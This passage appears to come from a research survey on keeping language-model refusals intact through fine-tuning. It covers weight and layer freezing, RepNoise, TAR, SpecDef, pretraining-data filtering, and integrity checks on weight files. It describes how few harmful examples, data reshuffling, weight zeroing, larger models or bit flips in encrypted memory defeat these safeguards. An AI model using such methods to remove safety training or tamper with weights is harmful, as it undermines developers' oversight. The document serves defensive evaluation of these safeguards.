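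### Weights that refusals depend on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the weights that Llama-2-7B-chat needs in order to refuse. They collected harmful requests together with the model's own refusals and gave every weight w the score

|w·g|

averaged over these examples, where g is the weight's gradient. The score estimates how much the loss would change if someone set the weight to zero. In the two-weight network with a target of 3, w1 = 2 has a gradient of −1 and w2 = 0.5 has a gradient of −4, so both weights score 2. Setting either of them to zero would raise the loss by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5, so the estimate is roughly right.

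Many weights that score high for refusals also matter for writing any sensible text. Wei and colleagues therefore computed a second score on harmless instructions and selected only the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for general use. They call these individual weights "neurons". Setting the selected weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the model's total, raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. When they removed the weights that scored highest for refusals without using the second score, accuracy fell to about 35%.

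The refusals clearly depend on these weights, but freezing them may not protect the refusals. The score measures the effect of removing a weight while everything else stays the same. In the two-weight network, for example, removing w1 makes the output 0, but changing w2 can still reverse the output when w1 is frozen.

### Training on harmless instructions

Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions. In each case they froze a growing share of the weights, starting with the most important ones for safety. They tested the result on 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases. The table gives the attack success rates:

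| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

After 100 examples, freezing almost half of the weights made no difference, and freezing two-thirds lowered the rate by only five points. After ten examples, freezing two-thirds cut the rate by more than half. But no reported run froze the same number of weights at random, so part of this improvement may come from training fewer weights.

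The NC State researchers mentioned in the first section got a better result with the same kind of data. They sorted a model's units by whether they serve safety, general usefulness or both. After ordinary full fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model gave harmful answers to 16.1% of harmful requests. The rate was 4.5% when they froze the safety units and all the mixed-purpose units during fine-tuning. The mixed-purpose units alone make up about 70% of the model, so this left less than a third of it to train. The improvement was smaller on Llama 3.

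There are at least three differences between the two experiments:

- **Damage without freezing.** The rates were 94% and 16.1%, even though both teams used Alpaca. Freezing may only work against mild damage, which would also explain why it helped Wei and colleagues after ten examples but not after 100.
- **What was frozen.** The NC State researchers froze whole units, which fixes their response to a given input. Wei and colleagues froze single weights scattered over each matrix, which doesn't.
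- **The test.** A keyword test counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. It can therefore give a much higher rate than a test that looks for harmful content.

It would take a comparison with the same training run and the same test to tell which of these matters most.

The NC State researchers also tried LoRA, which freezes every original weight. The harmful-answer rate was 25.2%, compared with 16.1% for full fine-tuning. This can happen because an adapter can change how a safety unit responds even when the unit's original weights are frozen. To keep the unit's response from changing, a developer also has to avoid applying the adapter to that unit.

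### Training only the least important weights

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* describes a more careful experiment on harmless data. Qi, Wu and colleagues scored each weight by

|σ·∂S/∂w|

S is the average probability that the model's answers to harmful requests are safe, as estimated by a separate judge model. The standard deviation σ, calculated from the model's weights, is a proxy for how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weight. The score |w·g| uses the weight's own size instead, so a weight close to zero gets a low score even if a small change to it would greatly affect refusals.

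To check the score, they added random noise to the 1% of weights that it ranked highest. On Llama-3 8B, this raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%. When they chose the top 1% using the type of score that Wei and colleagues used, the noise raised the rate to only 37.6%. Noise in a random 1% barely changed it (15.6%). The earlier experiment may therefore have left some of the weights that mattered for safety unfrozen.

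Qi and colleagues then froze the 90% of weights with the highest scores and trained only the other 10%. In a comparison run, they trained a random 10%. The table shows attack success rates after 1,000 training steps on GSM8K's maths problems. WildJailbreak is a second collection of harmful requests.

| Model | Test | Before | Random 10% | Lowest-scoring 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | HarmBench | 15.0% | 26.1% | 15.6% |
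| Llama-3 8B | WildJailbreak | 30.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | HarmBench | 32.0% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | WildJailbreak | 58.0% | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | HarmBench | 13.0% | 23.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | WildJailbreak | 36.0% | 52.8% | 37.9% |

The two runs had the same number of trainable weights and learned the task equally well. On Llama-3, maths accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.8% with the random weights and to 78.0% with the lowest-scoring ones. The choice of weights must account for the difference in safety. Results were similar for news classification and medical questions. The reported safety loss of at most 1% is about right for HarmBench, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose by up to two points.

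Freezing badly chosen weights gave little protection. With RSN-Tune, an earlier method also meant to spare safety neurons, Llama-3 had a rate of 24.6% on HarmBench after the maths training, hardly better than with weights chosen at random.

This is good evidence that freezing can protect refusals while a model learns a harmless task. But the data for these three harmless tasks didn't reward the model for answering harmful requests. Training on harmful examples does reward this, and it can change any trainable weight that helps the model answer such requests.

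### Freezing a block of middle layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a small group of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Its method, SPPFT, freezes all the weights in these layers during fine-tuning and trains the other layers. The original tests used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teach a model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. SPPFT largely preserved refusals, while full fine-tuning destroyed them.

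Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests and answers that complied with them. They froze exactly the layers that the original paper gives for each of four models, such as layers 6 to 12 (counting from 0) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All four models refused at least 93% of harmful requests before training and between 0% and 19% afterwards.

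Gemma 2B had the highest refusal rates, refusing 12% to 19% of requests with the middle layers frozen and 1% to 9% with nothing frozen. But a control run that froze the same number of layers higher up reached 4% to 15%. Freezing the published layers did not do clearly better than the control on any of the four models. Freezing the middle layers did not keep the models refusing, though those layers may well be where the models recognise malicious requests.

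### Freezing every layer up to the point of recovery

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues first located the damage and then froze the layers where they had found it. They fine-tuned each of six models from four families on 100 harmful examples, then ran the damaged model and the original on the same text. At one layer, they replaced all the damaged model's internal values with the original's, for every token, and let the damaged model's later layers finish the computation.

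In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at layer 12 restored refusals for at most 5% of harmful requests, while doing it at layer 15 restored them for 77% to 91%. Fine-tuning had also changed the later layers, but they could still produce a refusal if they received the right values. This suggests that the decisive damage is in the layers up to layer 15, and that freezing those layers should prevent it.

The damaged models' internal values still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal values and applied it unchanged to the damaged model. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the classifier ranked the harmful one higher in 75% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model and layer. This distinction mostly comes from pretraining, since models without any safety training separated the two kinds of request almost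 as well. Training on the harmful examples therefore changed how the models responded to harmful requests more than it changed this internal distinction.

They then started again from the original models, froze every layer up to about the point of recovery, and repeated the fine-tuning with adapters only in the later layers. Unlike ordinary LoRA, this keeps the frozen layers' combined weights fixed. In a control run, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network to test whether the position of the frozen layers mattered.

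An answer counted as a refusal if it was fluent and had a typical refusal phrase near the beginning. Separately, the judge model Llama-Guard 3 classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The ranges in the table cover three training runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before | Refusals, frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, frozen | Unsafe, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
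| Llama-3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

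Refusals almost disappeared on all six models, just as they did with nothing frozen. But freezing lowered the share of unsafe answers, from around 90% to between 23% and 63% on OLMo-2 13B. The control lowered it much less or not at all, so this partial protection depended on which layers were frozen.

The two tests can disagree because a model may decline without using any of the usual phrases. Lee and colleagues found that 30% of 1,800 answers from the six models with frozen layers contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by the judge. Without freezing, the share was 7%. About two-thirds of the answers rated safe despite having no refusal phrase contained a legal or ethical warning. In one, the model simply replied that the requested program would be "highly illegal and unethical".

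The earlier result of 89% with two-thirds of the weights frozen was based on refusal phrases alone, so some of the answers it counted may have been safe. The share of safe answers without a refusal phrase varies a lot between models. It was more than half on OLMo-2 13B but 9% on Llama-3.1 8B, where freezing barely helped by either measure.

The result also held with full fine-tuning instead of adapters. On Llama-3.1 8B, freezing the same 18 layers again left refusals at 0% to 1%, and 67% to 85% of answers were unsafe. The model with frozen layers fitted the harmful examples about as well as the one with nothing frozen, with a training loss of 0.14 to 0.16 compared with 0.13 to 0.17. The remaining layers had ample capacity to learn the new behaviour, as expected from the theorems on small trainable parts.

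### The damage moves to other layers

Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning creates new routes around frozen weights, but their experiment didn't look for such routes. Lee and colleagues did, by repeating the side-by-side comparison on the models with frozen layers. On Llama-3.1 8B, they tried several boundaries and each time looked for the first layer at which the original values brought back at least half of the refusals that the comparison could restore. With three training runs, the results were:

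| Layers frozen | First layer that restores refusals |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15 in all three runs |
| 0–5 | 15 in all three runs |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

The point of recovery stayed at or near layer 15 as long as that layer could train, but moved to layer 27 or 28 once it was frozen.

The point of recovery has to move up somewhat, because the model is identical to the original below the boundary, and swapping in the original's values there changes nothing. With layers 0–17 frozen, the point of recovery can't be lower than layer 18. On Llama-3.1, it was about ten layers higher than this minimum. The other five models give weaker evidence for a move, because their points of recovery were usually only two to four layers above the boundary, although in one run on Qwen-2.5 14B it was nine layers above.

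Lee and colleagues confirmed the new location by swapping values in the other direction. Putting the damaged Llama model's values into the original model at layer 28, 30 or 31 cut refusals from at least 93% to 0%. Values from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusals at 70% to 85%, so the swap itself caused only a small part of the drop.

The trainable weights also changed more when there were fewer of them. With only the last four layers trainable, the update to each matrix was on average 57% larger than in the run with nothing frozen, although the total update was 45% smaller.

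Training can also move refusals to other parts of a network. In *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026), training gradually switches off the neurons that a model's refusals depend on, while rewarding the model for continuing to refuse. Other parts of the network eventually produce the refusals instead. An attack that removes safety neurons then has little success, even if it removes three times as many as it would need to on the original model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not consider fine-tuning attacks, so the method may not help against those. But the result supports the view that many different sets of weights can learn to refuse. If so, a list of safety weights describes one particular trained model and can go out of date as soon as the rest of the network trains.

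### How little has to stay trainable

Lee and colleagues froze all but the last one or two layers and again trained on 100 harmful examples. On four of the six models, the refusal rate still fell to between 0% and 13%.

The two OLMo models were exceptions. OLMo-2 7B still refused 33% to 50% of harmful requests with the last two layers trainable, and 66% to 73% with only the last layer trainable. OLMo-2 13B refused 71% to 78% with the last two layers trainable, and 90% to 96% with only the last. In the runs with a single trainable layer, the judge found no unsafe answers from the 13B model. The position of the trainable layers mattered here as well, since the 13B model refused at most 3% of requests with only the first two layers trainable.

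It isn't clear why the OLMo models held up better. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen-2.5 14B is larger than both and had a refusal rate of only 7% to 10% with a single trainable layer. But at most 3% of its answers were unsafe, so the freeze worked very well by that measure despite failing on refusals. A developer might accept that result if the main goal is to prevent dangerous answers, but not if the goal is clear refusals.

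Freezing the later layers instead also failed to preserve most refusals. With only the first four layers trainable, refusals fell to 32% or less on all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Freezing only a middle block of layers therefore leaves enough trainable weights below it for training to remove most refusals.

Freezing all but the last layer also leaves a customer very little to train. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0–17 in their only test of how well a model learned a useful task, so it is unknown how much freezing more layers would impair that learning.

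### A few harmful examples

Freezing worked much better when there were only a few harmful examples. The table shows refusal rates after fine-tuning on small numbers of them with the layers frozen up to about the point of recovery. The control again froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Frozen | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
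| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 7B, the frozen models refused about as often as before training, and the control shows that having fewer trainable weights doesn't fully explain this. Freezing only partly protected refusals on Tulu and Qwen. On Yi, the control worked almost as well, so that result is weak evidence about position. OLMo-2 13B is missing because five or ten harmful examples didn't reliably remove its refusals even with nothing frozen.

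The number of harmful examples the protection can withstand depends on the model. On Llama-3.1, it held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2 7B took more examples to damage in the first place, which may partly explain why it looks much safer than Llama-3.1 at 25 examples in the table.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service is more likely to receive a mixture of useful and harmful examples. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on such mixtures, using 100 examples in total. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model refused 74–92% of harmful requests if layers 0–17 were frozen, at most 10% if nothing was frozen, and at most 6% in the control. With layers 0–17 frozen, the refusal rate fell to 8–14% when 15% of the examples were harmful, and to 4% or less when 35% were.

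Freezing the layers only slightly reduced how well the model learned the harmless task. The loss on held-out answers to that task was 1.94 before training. With 5% harmful data, it fell to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the layers frozen, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 with nothing frozen. Freezing also had little effect on the harmless task at higher shares of harmful data, so improvement on that task does not show whether the model has stopped refusing.

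These percentages are hard to apply to larger datasets. In a set of 100 examples, 5% means five harmful ones and 15% means fifteen. The results for mixed data are consistent with those for purely harmful data, where freezing worked at ten examples and failed by 25. This suggests that the number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. If so, 1% harmful data could make freezing fail in a dataset of 10,000 examples, because 100 of them would be harmful. But the 9,900 harmless examples might weaken their effect. The experiments don't settle this, so a company that relied on freezing would have to test it at the size of its customers' datasets.

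### Accidental and deliberate damage

Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidents, at least for a company that controls the training run. If a customer's data are harmless, training only the weights that matter least for safety can preserve most refusals, as Qi and colleagues found on three models. If the data accidentally include a few harmful examples, freezing the right layers can also help. But in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning on 50 ordinary instructions was enough to make the freeze fail. A company would still need to test each model after fine-tuning, preferably for both refusals and harmful content.

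Someone who wants to remove the refusals can overcome a freeze by adding more harmful examples. On Llama-3.1 8B, at most 15 more examples made a working freeze fail. The attacker doesn't need to know which layers are frozen, because ordinary training changes whichever trainable weights reduce the loss. Choosing the frozen weights more accurately might raise the number of examples needed, but on all six models 100 were enough to defeat a freeze based on the measured location of the damage. The projections and penalties described earlier are meant to constrain how the trainable weights change, which addresses the right problem, but their results also vary a lot between models.

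## Making released weights hard to retrain

Freezing is an instruction to a training program, so anyone who downloads the weights can remove that instruction and train all of them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that once weights are public, the provider cannot enforce any defence that acts during or after fine-tuning.

Some researchers have therefore tried to change the weights before release so that harmful training on them works badly. The methods below try to remove what harmful training builds on, or to make training itself unstable. They don't rely on accidental zero gradients, which are too easy to undo.

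### Representation noising

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) aimed to make harmful fine-tuning take more steps than an attacker's budget allows. They also wanted the model to keep its abilities, resist training on harmful examples that the developer hadn't used, and remain trainable on harmless tasks.

Their method, RepNoise, trains the model before release with the loss

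L = L_harmless + α·L_noise − β·L_harmful

The first term preserves ordinary abilities. The last has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely. The middle term pushes each layer's internal values on harmful text towards random noise. The reasoning is that ordinary safety training leaves intact the internal values that produce harmful answers, so fine-tuning can quickly reuse them.

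Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-chat 7B, with and without a defense against harmful retraining, on 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model then scored 0.72 to 0.74 and the defended model scored 0.12 or 0.13. The defended model also learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

RepNoise's protection depended on changing the earliest layers. The method worked almost as well when layers 20–31 were frozen while it was applied, but freezing the earliest layers instead left no protection, and harmful fine-tuning brought the score to 0.72 or 0.73. Rosati and colleagues also reported that higher learning rates, more data or harmful questions from a different collection could defeat the method.

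### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, included the attack in the developer's own training. Their method, TAR, works like this when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal values on dangerous text.
2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps.
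3. Work out which weight changes would leave the attacked copy less certain about the next token of dangerous text.
4. Apply those changes to the original model, together with changes that preserve its other abilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 750 times in the main experiments.

Step 4 approximates the gradient, because computing it exactly would require backpropagating through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original weights.

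The test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without a safeguard. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With RMU, the unlearning method mentioned earlier, the corresponding scores were 31.2% and 64.9%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. It protected refusals less well, with an average attack success rate of 63.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

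An average over 26 attacks is a generous measure here. An attacker can try several and keep the best result.

### What durability tests found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the original attacks on both methods with the developers' models and code. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

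TAR had the same problem. In the original tests, two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. When each attack was run five times, the best run of every attack passed 60%. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. Part of TAR's protection came from enormous gradients that damaged the model in the first few steps, so the protection was weak against training runs that got through those steps intact.

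Qi and colleagues also found that an early version of the TAR model had kept more knowledge than the standard test showed. It scored about 25% with the usual prompt format but over 45% when they asked the same questions in the model's chat format. A later version fixed this, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on GSM8K's maths problems was 4.8%, down from 74.4% before TAR.

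TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version of their paper says hundreds.

The broadest test so far is *TamperBench*, which covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 settings for the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge test score by no more than 10%. They rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Every model, including five with built-in defences, reached at least 0.74 under some attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored about 18% on general knowledge even before the attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

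Defences did better when Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this setting, the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Llama-3-8B improved only from 0.56 to 0.41. So these methods may help against accidents, much as freezing does, even though they fail against a determined attacker.

### How curvature limits the learning rate

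RepNoise and TAR were tested in experiments, but they came without a theory of how much they should slow training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives one based on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction.

Suppose the loss depends on two weights as

½·(10,000·u² + v²)

The curvature is 10,000 for u and 1 for v. A step of gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − 10,000η and v by 1 − η. If η is above 0.0002, the first factor is below −1, and u moves further from zero on every step. With η just below 0.0002, training is stable, but each step removes only 0.02% of v, so v takes about 5,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its starting value (0.9998^5,000 ≈ 0.37). If both curvatures were 1, a single step with η = 1 would bring both weights to zero.

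A developer can raise the curvature through the weight matrices. In the network f = w3·w2·w1·x, the second derivative of the output with respect to w1 and w3 is w2·x, so making w2 10,000 times larger makes this derivative 10,000 times larger too. In a full-sized network, the corresponding block of second derivatives is often a product of matrices A·B·C, where B is one of the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues proved that

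σ₁(H) ≥ σ_r(A)·σ₁(B)·σ_s(C)·cos θ₁·cos θ₂

H is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch an input. σ_r(A) and σ_s(C) are singular values of the other two factors, which depend on the data and the other layers. The cosines measure how well B's strongest direction lines up with those of A and C. If it lines up badly, a cosine can be close to zero and the bound becomes weak, so altering several layers can help.

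### The same function with slower training

Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers' weight matrices by a number α. It then inserts an extra layer after each to cancel the change, which would otherwise ruin the model. In the main experiments, SpecDef altered the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even with α at one billion, the model's scores on standard tests changed by at most one percentage point.

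Two separate copies of the two-weight network start with w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5. The developer changes the first copy's weights to 200 and 0.005, which leaves its output the same for every input. This raises the largest curvature from about 4 to about 40,000, so training both copies together with plain gradient descent requires a learning rate below 0.00005. At 0.000025, the first step removes only about 0.01% of the second copy's error, although the developer didn't change that copy's weights.

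The first copy, however, gets from an output of 1 to a target of 3 in a single step at that learning rate. High curvature slows learning in the flatter directions, but anything training can learn in the steep direction may go very quickly. The paper's formulas give a number of training steps that is always enough, but training can finish sooner, so they don't determine how large the slowdown is. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well SpecDef protects a real model.

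Rounding also limits how small a useful learning rate can be. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 0.00000006 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, so if training requires a small enough learning rate, many updates disappear completely. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models already fail to learn at learning rates below one in a million.

### Optimisers that scale each weight separately

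Adam weakens the effect because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. In the example with u and v, if both start at 1, their gradients are 10,000 and 1, but Adam's first step moves both by about the same amount, so training along the flat direction is no longer held back. Adam helps less if the steep direction is a mixture of weights, such as u + v. Both weights then get similar large gradients, and rescaling each one doesn't separate the steep direction from the flat one.

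Because its steps keep roughly the size of the learning rate, Adam has a different problem with very large multipliers. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a target of 3, the first step has these effects on a single two-weight network:

| w1 and w2 before the step | Output before | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.0025 |
| 200 and 0.005 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 and 0.00005 | 1 | 21 |

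A moderate multiplier speeds up training, and a large one makes the output far overshoot the target. Experiments with AdamW on the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. Training took 580 steps to reach the target score without SpecDef and 16 steps with α = 1,000, although at least one of those runs damaged the model. With α = 10,000, every run broke the model. Three optimisers designed to handle curvature better didn't get around SpecDef either. The most successful was Muon, but every run with it still broke the model at α = 100,000.

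Rosati and colleagues then compared defences on relearning WMDP's biosecurity material. They counted the steps until a model scored over 60%, and treated a doubling of perplexity as a broken model. The table gives the average at whichever of the tested learning rates was fastest:

| Defence | Score before | Steps to pass 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20% | 20 |
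| RMU (unlearning) | 26% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | 126 |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20% | Model broke first |

SpecDef clearly did best, but it blocks harmless training too. For example, a hospital couldn't fine-tune such a model to summarise medical notes. SpecDef therefore fails the 2024 condition that a defended model should stay trainable. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods might slow training only on particular kinds of data.

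### Higher costs and impossibility

The same paper proves that this kind of protection has a limit. Under common assumptions about the data and activation functions, a developer who rewrites a network without changing its function can raise the curvature without bound only by changing the weight matrices. A second theorem shows that an attacker who understands this can restore fast training with a larger model. The extra size grows only logarithmically with the developer's multiplier.

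Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to all the layers of a small model, SmolLM2-360M, and measured how much undoing it increased model size, memory use and training time. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times as large, and undoing one of 10 million required a model about ten times as large. With the larger multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Those increases might stop someone with one small graphics card but would hardly stop a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing training can help prevent accidental removal of safeguards but can't secure a model against capable attackers.

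Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings of household safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model could have a similar rating, such as the number of training steps it withstands under a stated set of attacks, but the rating would be useful only if the tests included the attacks people are likely to try.

The fine-tuning steps needed to retrain the model also have to be expensive to run. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps in one recent study cost about $200. The models were fairly small, and the post notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

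No choice of weights can make retraining impossible, since someone with enough data and computing power could always train from scratch. At best, such a defence can make retraining take about as much data and computing power as training from scratch.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data before training. Fine-tuning can still remove the model's refusals, but the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. An update as small as the 13 trained numbers discussed earlier couldn't store a missing laboratory protocol, so an attacker would have to find it elsewhere and train the model on it.

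The $200 estimate refers to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which reports that models trained on filtered data appear to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. The table's result of 126 steps looks much worse. The attacks behind these two results probably differed in learning rate and training text. The learning rate certainly matters, since at the next lower rate that Rosati and colleagues tried, the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps. The filtered model was also pretrained separately, so its place in the table is only a rough guide.

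Still, filtering held up better than any unlearning method in that comparison, and better than RMU in Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment.

Filtering has drawbacks too. The developer has to decide on the filter before the most expensive part of training. The filtered model in the table still scored 41% at the start, well above guessing, perhaps because some questions need only general biology or because the filter missed some text. A user can also put the missing information into the prompt. Filtering does little about harmful requests that need no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter, because a model that can write ordinary letters has the skill to write threatening ones.

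## Access control, checksums and weights fixed in hardware

To stop other people from changing a weight, a developer has to control the file or device that stores it, because anyone with their own copy of the file can change any number in it. Retraining a copy doesn't require special equipment. *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* describes a tool that trains LoRA adapters and merges them into the base weights on ordinary graphics cards and phone chips.

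After releasing the weights publicly, a developer can still make changes to them detectable. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers gives stronger protection, because customers can't edit them there. Building them into a chip is stronger still, because even the developer can't change them on that chip.

### Detecting a changed file

A checksum is a short number computed from a file, which should change if the file does. With a simple checksum, it is easy to change the file without changing the checksum. For example, if the checksum of the two-weight network were the sum of its weights, changing them from w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5 to w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 1 would leave the checksum at 2.5, although the output for x = 1 would rise from 1 to 1.5. Developers therefore use cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find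 two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash helps only if the user has the right one to compare with. Someone who can replace the weight file on a website can often replace the hash posted next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the private key can't make a valid signature for a different file.

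None of this stops a user from retraining the model, discarding the signature and running the result. A signature also covers only its own file. A LoRA adapter usually comes as a separate file, so a user can add one without invalidating the base model's signature.

Customers who use a model on someone else's server can't inspect the weights file, but hardware attestation gives them some evidence of which weights the server is running. Certain processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer, which they use to sign a report with hashes of the software they have loaded. The report can include a hash of the weights if the developer sets the system up that way. The server's operator can still run a changed model, but the report would then show a different hash, and the customer could refuse to send any data.

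Attestation can also restrict access if the developer encrypts the weights and gives the key only to machines with the right attestation report. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a 2024 playbook from the research organisation RAND. The playbook lists 167 measures for protecting weights and recommends decrypting the weights only inside a verified enclave, an isolated part of a processor. The aim is to prevent copying, but a user who never gets the decrypted weights can't retrain them either.

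### Numbers that change without training

Freezing prevents changes by the optimiser, but people can still edit weights directly. Wei and colleagues removed most of Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals by setting selected weights to zero.

Quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits, is a much more common change. In *TOM*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish rounding that needs no further training from methods that build it into training. Some models allow only −1, 0 and 1 as weights, and they report that rounding a trained model to these values can turn up to 94% of the weights in some layers into zeros. Rounding changes frozen and trainable weights alike. The rounded file's hash won't match the original's, even if the two models behave almost identically.

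Memory faults can change weights while a model is running. If w2 = 0.5 is stored in bfloat16 and its sign bit flips, it becomes −0.5, and the network's output for x = 1 changes from 1 to −1. If the highest bit of the exponent flips instead, w2 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. These faults can happen by accident or be caused by an attacker.

Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from altering weights. *Tessera* (2026) describes a system that sends encrypted weights to an AI processor using AES in counter mode. In this mode, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker with physical access to the memory could therefore change weights without being able to read them, and the system would not detect the change.

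*Tessera* proposes a tree of hashes as a remedy. The hardware would hash each block of weights, then hash those hashes in groups, and continue until a single root hash remained, which it would keep inside the enclave. If the hashes were grouped in pairs, checking one of a million blocks would take about 20 further hashes. A mismatch would stop the transfer before the altered weights reached the processor. The tree is planned as future work, so the current design doesn't have this protection.

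*SANAI* (2026) puts the check bits inside the weights, which saves memory. Its test network is an image classifier with 140,384 eight-bit weights in blocks of 16. An attacker who knows where the check bits are still can't forge them without a secret number on the chip. The hardware flags damaged blocks, and software repairs them afterwards. Repairing blocks as fast as the chip reads them would have required a second memory as large as the weight file. Putting check bits into the weights presumably changes some of them slightly, so the check bits have to be added before anyone records the values they are meant to preserve.

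### Keeping the weights on the provider's servers

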